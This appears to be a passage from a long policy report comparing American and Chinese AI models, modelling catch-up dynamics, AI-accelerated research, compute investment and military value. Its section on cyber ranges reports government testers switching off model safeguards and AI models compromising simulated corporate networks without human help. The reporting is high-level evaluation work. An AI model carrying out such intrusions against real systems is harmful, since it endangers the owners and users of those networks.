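CAISI found the values of θ and δ that best fit the results, weighting the five subjects equally. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 460 points higher than V4 on CAISI's scale, where each additional 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. If V4 had an even chance of solving a task, GPT-5.5 would solve it about 93 percent of the time.

DeepSeek's own results suggested a much shorter lag. On the benchmarks it chose to report, V4 was roughly level with Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On one of CAISI's mathematics tests, V4 scored 97 percent and GPT-5.5 scored 100. V4 was much further behind on two other tests. It scored 44 percent to GPT-5.5's 78 on PortBench, a private test in which models rewrite programs in another programming language, and 46 percent to 79 on private puzzles from ARC-AGI-2,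 a test of abstract reasoning.

CAISI chose its benchmarks before it saw the results, so it could not have picked the ones on which V4 did badly. But CAISI is an American agency, and The Decoder's *China is falling behind in the AI race* suggests that it probably has a political agenda. CAISI's chart showed the gap widening over time, while an index from the research company Artificial Analysis showed it staying fairly steady, according to The Decoder.

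CAISI's next result, in *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), was better for China. It found that GLM-5.2, which Zhipu released in June, matched GPT-5.2 from six months earlier and, in cybersecurity, Opus 4.6 from only four months earlier. Zhipu had placed GLM-5.2 between Claude Opus 4.7 and 4.8 in coding, which would put it at most two months behind. NDTV reported a similar estimate to CAISI's from Britain's AI Security Institute, which found that V4 and GLM-5.2 performed like closed models from four to seven months earlier, compared with six to ten months for most of 2025.

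### Near parity on a leaderboard

Stanford's *AI Index Report 2026*, by contrast, found that the gap between the best American and Chinese models had largely closed, according to Caixin Global's *U.S. and China Reach Near-Parity in AI Model Performance, Report Finds* (2026). In March 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 scored 1,503 on a leaderboard based on people's preferences, 2.7 percent more than Dola-Seed-2.0 from the Chinese company ByteDance.

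The percentage is not very informative, because the scale's zero point is arbitrary. If the leaderboard's operators added 1,000 points to every score, the gap would fall to 1.6 percent without any change in the models. The 40-point difference between the two models is more useful. On the usual scale for these leaderboards, it means that people would prefer Claude's answer about 56 percent of the time. That is a real but small advantage in everyday conversation, where many questions are too easy to separate good models. The gap had been smaller in February 2025, when R1 was 0.4 percent behind o1.

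Other percentage estimates of the gap between Chinese and US models also cannot show how many months Chinese models have gained. According to *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%*, an article on ChinaTechNews.com (2026), Bloomberg Intelligence estimated that Chinese models were 6 percent behind in June 2026, down from 9 percent in May and an average of 10 to 15 percent over the previous year. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), from the state-run newspaper China Daily, put the gap at around 3 percent in October. The Chinese models may well have gained ground, but if the underlying scores have a maximum, part of this convergence would happen anyway as every model approached it.

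### The argument over Kimi K3

Moonshot's Kimi K3 made the disagreement much sharper in July 2026. In Moonshot's own tests, K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of 35 benchmarks, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 and Claude Fable 5 on 12. Ryan Fedasiuk of the American Enterprise Institute, a Washington think tank, titled a report "China has caught up in frontier AI", according to Flanders-China's *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3 model reduces AI gap with U.S.*

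The pseudonymous blogger scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, compared K3 with the American record on two indexes. K3 was 1.2 to 1.6 months behind on the Artificial Analysis index and 4.4 to 5.3 months behind on a preliminary version of Epoch AI's index. Agent tasks and short programming problems, both strengths of K3, make up 58 percent of the Artificial Analysis index. Epoch AI's index gives more credit for success on benchmarks that are difficult for most models.

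K3's abilities were very uneven. It ranked first on a leaderboard where people judge the web pages that models build, but it solved only about 39 percent of the hardest problems in FrontierMath, a test of expert mathematics, according to The Decoder. Some OpenAI and Anthropic models solved close to 90 percent.

The gap in hacking was also wide. The British and American institutes examined K3 together in the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In a simulated attack on a company network, K3 completed 17 of 32 steps on average, while the best American models completed 28.5. In 41 tests of exploiting software flaws, K3 never managed to run its own code on the target, while the best models did so in about 20. Axios' *AI race splits in two as China wages open-weight insurgency* (2026) reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had said in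 May that China was six to 12 months behind in the most dangerous cyber capabilities. The K3 tests are compatible with that estimate but do not measure the gap in months.

In *On Kimi K3*, Zvi Mowshowitz's best guess was that K3 was six months behind overall, and he put the gap at no less than four. He also thought K3 was probably weaker in practice than on benchmarks. His figure is a personal judgement, but it is close to the estimate from Epoch AI's index.

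The main estimates for 2026 are these:

| Chinese model | Basis of the estimate | Estimated lag |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | Benchmarks that DeepSeek chose, as CAISI interpreted them | About two months |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | CAISI's public and private benchmarks | About eight months |
| GLM-5.2 | CAISI's public and private benchmarks | Six months overall, four in cybersecurity |
| Kimi K3 | Artificial Analysis index, by scaling01 | 1.2 to 1.6 months |
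| Kimi K3 | Preliminary ECI, by scaling01 | 4.4 to 5.3 months |
| Kimi K3 | Judgement of Mowshowitz | At least four months, probably six |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro | Raschka's comparison of 3 December | About three months |

Most estimates based on broad or private tests put the lag at four to eight months. The shorter estimates tend to come from the developers or from tests weighted towards programming. Raschka's December estimate of three months may reflect real progress since the summer, but he used a different measure, so it does not establish a trend.

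These figures all measure past lags, but scaling01 also tried to estimate how long China would have to wait to match today's best model. If recent trends continued, a Chinese model would match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, announced in April 2026, in about March 2027. That 11-month wait is roughly twice the past lag measured for K3, because Mythos Preview was well above the American trend. The forecast extends a straight-line trend, and its margin of error runs from under nine months to over 14.

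### Reasons to adjust the estimates

Developers can tune their models to public benchmarks, which makes a follower seem closer than it is. Epoch AI reports evidence that open-weight models do worse than closed ones on private tests, plausibly for this reason. The PortBench results of DeepSeek V4 and GLM-5.2 fit that pattern. GLM-5.2 scored 42 percent and Opus 4.8 scored 61 percent, although Zhipu had described the two as close.

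Comparing public releases also understates the gap when American companies have better models they haven't released. Anthropic's employees had access to Mythos Preview on 24 February 2026, six weeks before the company announced it. The public had to wait until June for Fable 5, which has a similar score. If a Chinese company had finished an equally good model in mid-June and released it within days, the comparison would have shown a lag of about a week, although Anthropic had been using such a model for almost four months. Chinese developers may delay releases too, but scaling01 thinks American companies do more safety testing, which could add about a month to the true gap.

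Other biases make China look further behind. Most studies compare one Chinese model with the best American model at the time, which may come from any of several companies. A typical American company also trails this combined frontier. scaling01 found that Google's recent trend on the Artificial Analysis index was below that of the Chinese developers.

Testers can also underestimate a model they do not know how to set up. GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on CAISI's mathematics tests until CAISI used a prompt Zhipu had written for the model. In later tests, CAISI switched off some safeguards on American models to measure their full abilities. Ordinary customers cannot do this, so for them the practical gap in hacking, for example, may be smaller than CAISI measured.

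The measured gap also depends on when it is measured. Suppose a Chinese company is four months behind the frontier when it releases a model, and it releases the next one six months later. If the frontier moves steadily, the company's lag grows to ten months just before the new release and averages seven. Commentators tend to measure the gap just after an impressive model comes out, when it is usually short. Epoch AI avoids this bias by averaging the gap over every day.

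This effect could soon grow. In November 2026 new American rules restricted Chinese developers' access to overseas data centres, and OpenAI and Anthropic made their models harder to distil. The News International's *US chip curbs and distillation crackdown slow Chinese AI model rollouts* (2026) reports that these measures were delaying releases such as Zhipu's GLM-5.5. Moonshot expects the gap between its major releases to grow from the usual six months to 12 or more if it loses all its overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). In the example above, doubling the interval would raise the average lag from seven months to ten, even if each new model were still four months behind at release.

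Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, reports that Chinese models could end up as much as nine months behind. It is too early to see this in the scores. Raschka's figure from early December was still three months, so the measures had not yet had such an effect.

### Companies with and without compute

Comparing countries makes it hard to separate compute from skill, because the United States has more of the first and an early lead in the second. Some companies have much more of one than the other. Epoch AI's estimates for several models from 2025 show how loosely training compute and capability were connected:

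| Model | Release | Estimated training compute (operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | January 2025 | 4.0 × 10²⁴ | 139.3 |
| xAI Grok 3 | February 2025 | 3.5 × 10²⁶ | 138.7 |
| Meta Llama 4 Maverick | April 2025 | 2.2 × 10²⁴ | 132.7 |
| xAI Grok 4 | July 2025 | 5.0 × 10²⁶ | 147.4 |
| OpenAI GPT-5 | August 2025 | 6.6 × 10²⁵ | 150.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | December 2025 | 4.2 × 10²⁴ | 144.6 |

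Elon Musk founded xAI in 2023, years after OpenAI and Google started. By July 2025, xAI's Grok 4 was level with OpenAI's o3 model, released three months earlier. A late start was therefore no great obstacle to a company that could buy a huge number of chips and hire experienced researchers in the United States.

xAI did not use its chips very efficiently, however. Grok 3 took nearly 90 times as much compute as R1 and scored slightly lower, partly because R1 had training in long reasoning and this version of Grok 3 did not. GPT-5 came out a month after Grok 4 and scored higher with about an eighth of the compute, though Epoch AI calls both of those compute estimates speculative. Having all that compute also did not keep xAI at the frontier.

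Meta is a clearer case of a company whose results didn't match its compute. It started early on large language models and showed that it had the basic skills by replicating GPT-3. By the end of 2025, it was using almost as much computing power as Anthropic. But in April 2025, its Llama 4 Maverick scored below the version of V3 that DeepSeek had released two weeks earlier, and was about seven months behind the American frontier. Meta had used less compute for Maverick than DeepSeek had for V3, so its problem was partly how it used its chips.

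Meta then recovered quickly. It hired many researchers from rival companies in mid-2025, and in April 2026 it released a closed model called Muse Spark. Muse Spark scored 155.1 on the newer edition of Epoch AI's index, a level that Anthropic and OpenAI had first passed two months earlier. A company with plenty of chips thus replaced much of its missing know-how within about a year. The new staff may not have caused the recovery, since Meta also built more data centres and other developers' methods kept spreading.

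DeepSeek had the opposite mix, with strong engineers and few chips. Its V3.2 came within 3 points of Grok 4 five months later, with less than 1 percent of the training compute. This figure exaggerates DeepSeek's efficiency because it leaves out failed experiments and what DeepSeek learned from American models and papers, which others had spent a great deal to produce. Even so, DeepSeek got much closer to the frontier than one would expect from its chips alone.

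These cases indicate that skill has a large effect on how close a developer can get to the frontier with a given amount of compute, but they do not show that skill can fully make up for a shortage. Every model that has led Epoch AI's index since 2023 has come from the United States. DeepSeek's founder and staff may also be exceptional, since companies that tried the same thing and failed get little attention.

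Even Anthropic started late. Its founders left OpenAI and started the company in 2021, after GPT-3 came out. Several of them had helped build that model. They brought the most important know-how with them and then raised the money for chips.

France's Mistral is the nearest equivalent outside the United States and China. Former researchers from Meta and DeepMind founded it in 2023. In May 2025 its Medium 3 model scored 134.9 on Epoch AI's index, with an uncertainty of several points, which put it about eight months behind the frontier. Mistral had far less money than the American companies, but experienced founders and moderate funding were enough to bring a middle power's company roughly as close to the frontier as Meta was at the time.

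## Whether a lead of months grows or fades

Chinese models were roughly two to eight months behind American ones in 2026, depending on the test. Whether that lag lasts depends on how much faster the leaders would advance than the followers if nobody could copy them, and on how much the followers learn from the leaders.

### A model of catching up

Let x be the gap between a leader and a follower, in points on a scale such as the Epoch Capabilities Index. A simple equation for how the gap changes each year is

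dx/dt = a − kx

Here a is how much faster the leader would advance than the follower if each worked alone, in points a year, and k is how strongly the follower learns from the leader. The learning term grows with x because a follower that is further behind has more to copy.

Suppose the leader gains 14 points a year, about the recent pace of the frontier, and the follower would gain 7 on its own, so the difference, a, is 7. Suppose also that k is 1, so each point of gap adds one point a year to the follower's pace through copying. When the gap is 7 points, copying adds 7 points a year, both sides gain 14, and the gap stops changing. For any k above zero, the gap settles at a/k.

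| | Gap now | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 5 years | Settles at |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a = 7, k = 1 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 | 7 |
| a = 7, k = 0.5 | 7 | 9.8 | 11.4 | 13.4 | 14 |
| a = 14, k = 1 | 7 | 11.4 | 13.1 | 14.0 | 14 |
| a = 7, k = 0 | 7 | 14 | 21 | 42 | No limit |
| a = 0, k = 1 | 7 | 2.6 | 0.9 | Below 0.1 | 0 |

A gap of 7 points is six months of progress at the leader's pace, which is within the range of the 2026 estimates. But nobody has measured a and k separately, and values of a = 3.5 and k = 0.5 would fit just as well.

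Under this equation, the gap's distance from a/k halves every 0.69/k years, or about every eight months if k is 1, whatever the gap is at first. A head start therefore has no lasting effect unless it makes the leader permanently faster or makes copying harder.

It could make the leader faster if better AI models speed up research. Let b be the extra pace, in points a year, that the leader gets from each point of its lead. The equation becomes

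dx/dt = a − (k − b)x

and the gap settles at a/(k − b). With a = 7, k = 1 and b = 0.5, that is 14 points. If b is as large as k, the gap grows without limit. The long-run question is therefore whether a lead helps the leader's research more than it helps the follower's copying.

### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* gives the most detailed figures from inside a frontier company. In the second quarter of 2026, the typical Anthropic engineer merged eight times as much code a day as in 2024, and as of May, Claude was writing more than 80 percent of the merged code. In a March poll of 130 research staff, the median respondent estimated that they produced four times as much with Mythos Preview as they would have without AI. Anthropic thinks the true gains are smaller than either the eightfold or the fourfold figure.

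Claude has improved most at reaching a goal that someone else has set. Anthropic asks each new model to make the code that trains a small AI model run as fast as possible. Claude Opus 4 made it about 3 times as fast in May 2025, and Mythos Preview made it about 52 times as fast in April 2026. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make it 4 times as fast. People are still better at choosing which problems to work on, though that gap is also narrowing.

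Writing eight times as much code speeds up research by less than eight times, because the rest of the work still takes time. Suppose writing code used to take half of the time in a research project. If it becomes eight times as fast and nothing else changes, the project takes 0.5 + 0.5/8 = 0.56 of its former time, so research goes about 1.8 times as fast. Thomas Kwa of METR, a group that evaluates what AI systems can do, used a different method and argued, according to METR's *Notes*, that the increase in code plausibly makes individual Anthropic researchers more than twice as productive.

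METR later estimated that Anthropic as a whole was making progress about twice as fast as before, and said that anything from 1.3 to 3 times would not be surprising. It guessed that AI was responsible for perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. From these figures, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) of the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calculate in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast. They had not expected such a large effect so soon. They now think that, unless developers deliberately slow down, 2027 will probably bring AI so good at research that a company would rather lose its human researchers than its AI ones.

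Public evidence of faster AI research is weaker. METR's *How much has discovery accelerated?* (2026) checked public records of discoveries for a change of pace around January 2026. The discovery of security flaws had clearly sped up. The OpenSSL encryption software, for example, had 6 recorded flaws in all of 2025 and 39 by early August 2026. Mathematics had probably sped up somewhat too. AI had helped settle three questions from well-known lists of open problems that year, though METR considers this weak evidence.

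METR found no clear acceleration in algorithmic progress. It examined seven long-running records, including the strength of the chess program Stockfish and the time needed to train a small language model in a public competition called the nanoGPT speedrun. The speedrun is the closest of the seven to frontier research. AI had made five contributions to it, but they added little to the total progress. METR calls this a puzzle, since other researchers had reported AI systems improving on the best known solution to every optimisation problem they tried. AI companies may be keeping their own discoveries secret.

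Measures of the AI models are also mixed. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated?* found that progress had sped up on three measures but not on a fourth. Those three mostly cover programming and mathematics, where a program can check the answers and reinforcement learning works well.

The evidence for a rough doubling thus comes mainly from one company. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, says that AI has been advancing "drastically faster" since about the summer, mostly because AI helps to build AI. He runs that company and can see evidence that outsiders can't check. The acceleration might also stop, and *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* lists shortages of data, compute and experiments among the possible reasons. Two of its authors say that no overwhelming evidence supports any of these reasons, so they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

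### Who gets the speed-up

Faster research widens the lag in months only if the leader gains more from it than the follower does. Suppose the leader's pace doubles from 14 to 28 points a year while k stays at 1. If the follower's own pace also doubles, from 7 to 14, a rises to 14 and the gap settles at 14 points. The leader now covers that distance in six months, so the lag in months is unchanged. If the follower's own pace stays at 7, the gap settles at 21 points, or nine months.

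Even an unchanged lag in months can therefore mean a larger difference in ability. Coefficient Giving's *The Staggering Welfare Consequences of Catch-Up Growth After AI* (2026) makes this point about national incomes by comparing countries to cyclists. If two cyclists stay 30 seconds apart, the distance between them grows when they go downhill, because they cover more road each second. Britain's income per person was about 5 times Mali's in 1800 and is about 25 times Mali's today, even though the technology of the Industrial Revolution eventually spread.

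AI followers should get much of the speed-up, since they can download open-weight coding agents or rent closed ones. But they may not get the best help with AI research. According to Anthropic's documentation for Fable 5, quoted by METR, the company limited the model's effectiveness on requests for frontier AI development, such as building pretraining systems. Competitors who rent the model therefore get good help with programming but weaker help with AI research. If other leaders did the same, a follower would have to rely on the best open-weight model or its own model for research.

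Larger data centres also favour the leader, and they will matter more as AI does more of the research, because each AI system doing research needs chips to run on. In *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, Parrack (2026) estimates that a leading American company has about 3.5 times as much compute as its Chinese counterpart, and thinks this could make its research about 1.9 times as fast when the two have equally good models. The speedup is smaller than the compute ratio because many experiments must wait for the results of earlier ones.

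Parrack's figures, which he offers as a rough guess, imply that research speed rises with roughly the square root of compute, so doubling the speed takes four times as many chips. If the figures are about right, compute gives American companies a real advantage in research speed even over a Chinese company with an equally good model, which is what a large value of *a* means in the equation.

### When the follower cannot see the frontier

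Leaders can make copying harder by publishing less, keeping their best models to themselves and improving security. Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from general release in April 2026, as the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Anthropic Is Sounding the Alarm on the Next Generation of AI* recounts. Rivals could read about what the model did, but most could not query it or train on its answers until a similar model came out in June.

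Governments can also cut followers off from frontier models, intentionally or not. *America Needs an Off-Ramp Between Doing Nothing and Shutting AI Down* (Rasser, 2026) reports that the US government's intervention in June took two of the most capable American models offline worldwide for 18 days. An outage that short wouldn't slow a follower much, but a year-long ban would leave it with little to distil.

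In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Anton Leicht draws the distinction that matters most here, between fast followers that work independently and those that depend on seeing the frontier. An independent follower has a small a, because it spends almost as much as the leader, and a k near zero. A dependent follower has a large a and a large k.

Suppose both followers are 5 points behind a leader that gains 14 points a year. The independent follower gains 13 points a year without help, so its gap grows by 1 point a year whatever the leader hides. The dependent follower gains only 4 points a year on its own, but its k of 2 keeps its gap at 5. If the leader then hides its best models and k falls to 0.5, the dependent follower's gap grows to about 11 points within a year and eventually to 20.

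Test scores would not have distinguished dependent followers from independent ones beforehand. Leicht doubts that the frontier will stay visible enough for dependent followers to keep up. He is no keener on independent followers, which he calls a "money drain" because they never have the best model to sell.

Hiding models is expensive for the leader too, because American AI companies rely on selling access to models nobody else has, as Leicht notes. A company is therefore more likely to sell its best model while trying to stop distillation, as Anthropic was still doing in July (Seth, 2026, *US hardens AI stance on China as Anthropic calls for extending lead*).

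Good security is also necessary, because a thief could take a hidden model. Parrack considers the American lead "functionally illusory" if China can steal the weights or algorithmic secrets and, citing a 2024 RAND study, says the companies are not on track to protect themselves against a state. But if one theft reduced the gap to zero, with a at 7 and k at 1, the gap would be back to 4.4 points after a year and about 6 after two, so the thief would have to keep stealing to stay level.

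### Why the lead might not grow

Secrecy has not worked well so far. Researchers still take what they know from one company to another, and DeepSeek needed only four months to follow o1, even though OpenAI kept its method private.

AI may also speed up copying. Suppose it doubles every rate, so that the leader gains 28 points a year, the follower gains 14 on its own, and k rises from 1 to 2. The gap still settles at 7 points, but the leader now covers that distance in three months instead of six. The lag in months therefore shrinks if invention and copying speed up equally. In practice some delays would remain, because even very skilled engineers need months for a large training run and years to build a new data centre.

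The leader's speed advantage could also shrink if returns to scale diminish or the leaders deliberately slow down. Parrack notes that failed training runs, forced pauses and a cancelled release have already delayed OpenAI by weeks to months. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) proposes legal speed limits that would stop AI from fully taking over its own development.

The catch-up equation suggests that a short pause would shrink the leaders' advantage only slightly in the long run. If they all stopped for two months, a 7-point gap would fall to about 4.9 points, but a year after they resumed it would be back to 6.2. This result doesn't extend to a pause of years. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making AI safe requires many years of slowdown, far longer than the American lead over China, and probably requires an international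 agreement.

### Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?

The same disagreement about copying appears in a debate over whether the leading AI country could come to dominate the world economy. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), by Tom Davidson, starts from the idea that AI and robots could let an economy use its output to create more workers. Growth would then get faster as the economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

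Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − cY₀t)

where Y₀ is output at the start, t is time in years and c is a constant. Take two economies with starting outputs of 2 and 1, and let c be 0.05. After five years they produce 4 and 1.3. After nine years they produce 20 and 1.8, so the larger one has gone from twice the size of the smaller one to 11 times.

Trade changes the result, because if the United States kept its present quarter of world output, the other countries could trade with one another and outgrow it. A country or bloc needs more than half of world output to outgrow the rest. Davidson thinks the United States could reach that share, because Britain's share rose eightfold during the Industrial Revolution, and a similar rise would take the United States to about 70 percent. The United States and its allies together already have more than half.

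Davidson finds copying the most convincing objection to the idea that a leading country could outgrow the rest of the world. AI is most valuable when combined with factories, workers and raw materials, most of which are outside the United States. Competing American companies would want to sell their AI to, say, German manufacturers, which would then build the new machines in Germany. Davidson concludes that the leading country probably could outgrow the world, but only through a large, coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. He is unsure whether any country would make that effort.

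A critic replied in the online discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* that leaks would mostly stop once AI systems did all the research, because no human employee would know the secrets and no human spy could get hired to learn them. The critic argued that even a small country could then outgrow the others if it had a head start of years, or perhaps months, and the others didn't attack it or cut off its trade.

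Davidson answered that new products would also spread faster in a fast-growing economy, and that copying should speed up as much as invention because a copier starts with more clues. The critic accepted this for cases where both sides have similar AI, but argued that if only the leader had superhuman AI, engineers elsewhere would still take its products apart at human speed, and their copies would be obsolete by the time they finished. Davidson agreed that this could happen, but said that companies such as ASML could refuse a bad deal and wait a few months to deal with the runner-up.

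So the critic's case needs a period in which one country has far better AI than any other. A lead of a few months might be enough if progress were a hundred times as fast as it is now, because those months would contain decades of progress at today's pace. If progress were only twice as fast, they would contain less than a year of it, and rivals could use their slightly older AI to help them copy the leader.

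### What a few months are worth militarily

*The Free World Must Prevail* (Situational Awareness, 2024) claims that superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people, would give its owner a decisive military advantage, perhaps comparable only to nuclear weapons. In *The Race to What?*, Bauschard (2026) asks how a slightly better model would lead to military domination when manufacturing, energy, logistics and alliances also matter. Cyberattacks offer the best evidence so far on this question, because the software itself carries out the attack.

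The UK government's AI Security Institute tests AI models by having them attack simulated computer networks. In April 2026, Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to beat the institute's small, weakly defended network. On 1 December, the institute reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy, our hardest cyber range to date* that the two OpenAI models had compromised its hardest simulated company network in every completed run, without human help. The median cost for GPT-6.2 Astra was $168. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, had never succeeded.

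The conditions helped the models, because the institute had switched off their safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave them extra access at the start. A real target would probably notice some attacks and respond. Still, if a follower had been eight months behind in this skill, its best model in December would have been about as good as the one that beat the weak network in April. By that measure, an eight-month lead could matter a lot in cyber conflict.

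How long the benefit lasts depends on what the leader does in those months. It could break into an opponent's networks and keep its access after the opponent catches up, or fix its own weaknesses before the opponent can find them. Anthropic says Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software within weeks, and that fixing them had become harder than finding them. If repairs take longer than the lead, a defender loses much of the benefit of its head start. Leicht therefore sees an open-weight model four months behind the leader as setting a deadline for defenders, because everyone, including terrorists, would soon have the same capability.

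Attacks have not yet grown as fast as the supply of flaws. The security company VulnCheck, quoted by METR, found that the number of newly recorded flaws rose 45 percent in the first half of 2026 compared with the previous six months, while the number known to have been exploited rose 10 percent. Attackers often exploit flaws months or years after their discovery, so the number exploited may still catch up.

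Parrack thinks the number of AI systems a country can run matters more than a lead of a few months. With about nine times China's compute, the United States could run about nine times as many AI agents, even if both countries had equally good models. It could assign several defenders to every Chinese attacker and have many left over. This would help most in large, long operations and less if attackers needed only one undetected break-in.

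### Using a technology well

The political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that over the long run, being first with a technology matters less than spreading it through the whole economy. In EIG's *AI and the Global Battle for Tech Supremacy* (2024), a podcast interview about his book *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers*, he applies this to general-purpose technologies, which can improve almost every industry. His main examples are steam, electricity and computers, and he expects AI to be another such technology.

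France produced many major breakthroughs of the First Industrial Revolution, but Ding says Britain gained more because more of its people understood applied mechanics. Between 1870 and 1913, the United States sent its best chemistry students to Germany for their doctorates and still overtook its rivals, because it trained a broader base of mechanical engineers. Japan led the world in consumer electronics in the 1980s, but it was slower than the United States to adopt computers in the rest of its economy, especially services.

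Adoption also took a long time, partly because companies had to reorganise. Factory owners first replaced their central steam engine with a single electric motor that drove the same shafts and belts. Productivity rose substantially only after they gave each machine its own motor and rearranged the factory. Ding expects AI to take decades to have its full effect for similar reasons. If so, a six-month lead in the best model would make little difference to the final result.

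His cases support this well for economic power, although a few countries over two centuries are not enough evidence to separate the effect of engineering skills from that of everything else that differed between them. The thesis also depends on no country being able to monopolise the frontier. That held for steam and electricity and has held for AI so far, but it would no longer hold if the leaders prevented most copying. AI agents may also spread faster than electric motors did, since a company can use one without rebuilding its factory. Ding gave the interview before agents wrote most of the code at any frontier company.

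In *The Diffusion of Military Power* (2010), Michael Horowitz also argues that whether an armed force adopts an innovation depends on how much it costs and how much the organisation has to change. Britain commissioned HMS *Argus*, the first aircraft carrier with a full-length flight deck, in 1918. It lost its lead when the American and Japanese navies learned to use carriers as their main striking force, while the Royal Navy used them mainly to support its battleships.

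Suicide bombing, another of Horowitz's cases, is cheap and needs little technology, yet established groups such as the Provisional IRA and the Basque group ETA never adopted it, while some newer groups without settled methods did. Religion and the need for popular support probably also explain some of this difference, so the case is less clear than that of the carriers.

Horowitz's theory suggests that a few months' lead in AI will be worth least where using it requires new equipment, training and command structures. An army that took five years to reorganise around AI-controlled drones would gain little from getting the best model six months early. Cyberattacks are the likely exception, because they don't need much money or a large organisation. A small team with access to the best model could use it the same week, at $168 a run.

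## What early investment buys a country

If a model's lead lasts only months, a country that spends early needs a return that outlasts any single model. It may gain trained people, sites with electricity, chips that other buyers are still waiting for, its own AI developer, control of part of the supply chain, or bargaining power over access to foreign models. These gains keep their value for anywhere from less than a year to decades.

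### Trained people

Canada paid for research on neural networks when few others would. From 2004 the Canadian Institute for Advanced Research supported a group led by Geoffrey Hinton of the University of Toronto, whose work helped start the present era of AI. Hinton joined Google in 2013, and his former student Ilya Sutskever co-founded OpenAI two years later. Canada gained the AI company Cohere, but most of the commercial return went to American companies. Research skills last a whole career, but the country that paid to develop them keeps them only while it can offer researchers comparable work.

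Knowledge of a leading company's current methods becomes outdated much sooner. Meta rebuilt much of its missing know-how within about a year, partly by hiring from rivals, so a country that hired similar people might have a year or two before others knew as much.

Britain invested in people who test models rather than build them. In 2023 it gave about £100 million to the taskforce that became its AI Security Institute, and American developers then let the institute examine models before release. But in September 2026 Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 without giving it to the institute first, although comparable American organisations had it, according to a Financial Times report described in TNW's *Anthropic skipped UK pre-release tests for Mythos 5.1, the FT reports*. This was the first time a developer had kept a major model from the institute before launch. The testers still have their skills,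 and the institute still publishes tests of the strongest OpenAI models, but its early access depended on the companies' goodwill and lasted about three years.

### Sites, power and a place in the queue

A site with permits and a grid connection can house several generations of chips. Its main value is the time it saves. Phillips-Robins and colleagues built a financial model of data centres and estimated that opening a 100-megawatt American site one year late would cost its owner more than $500 million over its life, or over 5 percent of the site's total value. Doubling the price of electricity would cost less. Losing typical state tax incentives would cost about 60 percent as much as the delay, and moderate tariffs on servers about a third as much.

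Their model ranks the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) highest, largely because big projects get built fastest there, and Germany lowest. A one-year delay would drop the United States to fifth, behind the UAE, Finland, Canada and India, and India would rise from fifth to second if it built a year faster. A country can therefore lose an early lead in sites within one construction cycle if permits and grid connections slow down, even though each finished site lasts for decades.

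Chips are different, because buyers have to wait for them and they age. An early order is worth little until the chips arrive and there is somewhere to run them. In October 2025 Nvidia agreed to supply South Korea's government and companies with more than 260,000 AI chips. Eight months later, Phillips-Robins and colleagues still listed the country among American allies with no major publicly known concentration of AI chips in operation.

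A developer without enough chips can rent them, at a high price. Anthropic pays $1.25 billion a month for xAI's Colossus data centre, according to Leicht. A year's rent would pay for about 160,000 chips in new data centres, at the prices Leicht assumes for a large project. Anthropic presumably pays this much because it needs the computing power now and a new site would take years.

Buying chips early gives a country a large share of the world's compute only briefly. World capacity has been growing about 3.3-fold a year, so a country that held 1 percent and bought nothing more would have 0.3 percent after one year, 0.09 percent after two and 0.03 percent after three. Its chips could still run useful models, but they would no longer be enough to try to train a frontier model.

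### Buying now or waiting

Whether a country should wait depends on what it wants the computing power for. If it wants a fixed capability, waiting saves a lot of money. At the rates Pilz and colleagues used, a model that costs $1 billion to train today would cost about $65 million in two years. Training its own copy of a 2026 model in 2026 would therefore be a poor use of public money, unless the country needed the model at once.

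If the country wants to stay near a moving frontier, the calculation gives the opposite result. Suppose it plans a data centre with 100,000 chips, which would cost about $9.5 billion at Leicht's prices. Around 80 percent, or $7.6 billion, would go on computing equipment and the other $1.9 billion on the site. Construction takes 42 months, as in Germany, and the country buys the chips when the building is ready. Chip performance per dollar improves 1.4-fold a year.

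| | Start the site in January 2027 | Start in January 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| Opening date | July 2030 | July 2032 |
| Computing power per dollar, compared with chips bought in January 2027 | 3.2 times | 6.4 times |
| Share of world compute at opening, with the early starter's share set at 100 | 100 | 18 |

By waiting two years, the country would get twice as much computing power for its money. But the world's capacity would have grown 11-fold in that time, so the country's share would be only 18% of what an early starter had. Growth that fast can hardly continue until 2032. If capacity only doubled each year, the late starter would have 49% of the early starter's share, which is still a large loss.

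Large cloud companies write off their servers over five or six years. After six years at the same rate of improvement, new chips would do 7.5 times as much work for the same money. A country should therefore spread its purchases over time, whichever year it starts.

The best compromise seems to be starting the slow parts early and leaving the expensive parts until later. In the example, the country could commit $1.9 billion to a site and start training staff while it waited to see how AI developed. If it then decided against the project, it would avoid spending the $7.6 billion. If it had done nothing, it could not easily recover the 42 months, however much it spent.

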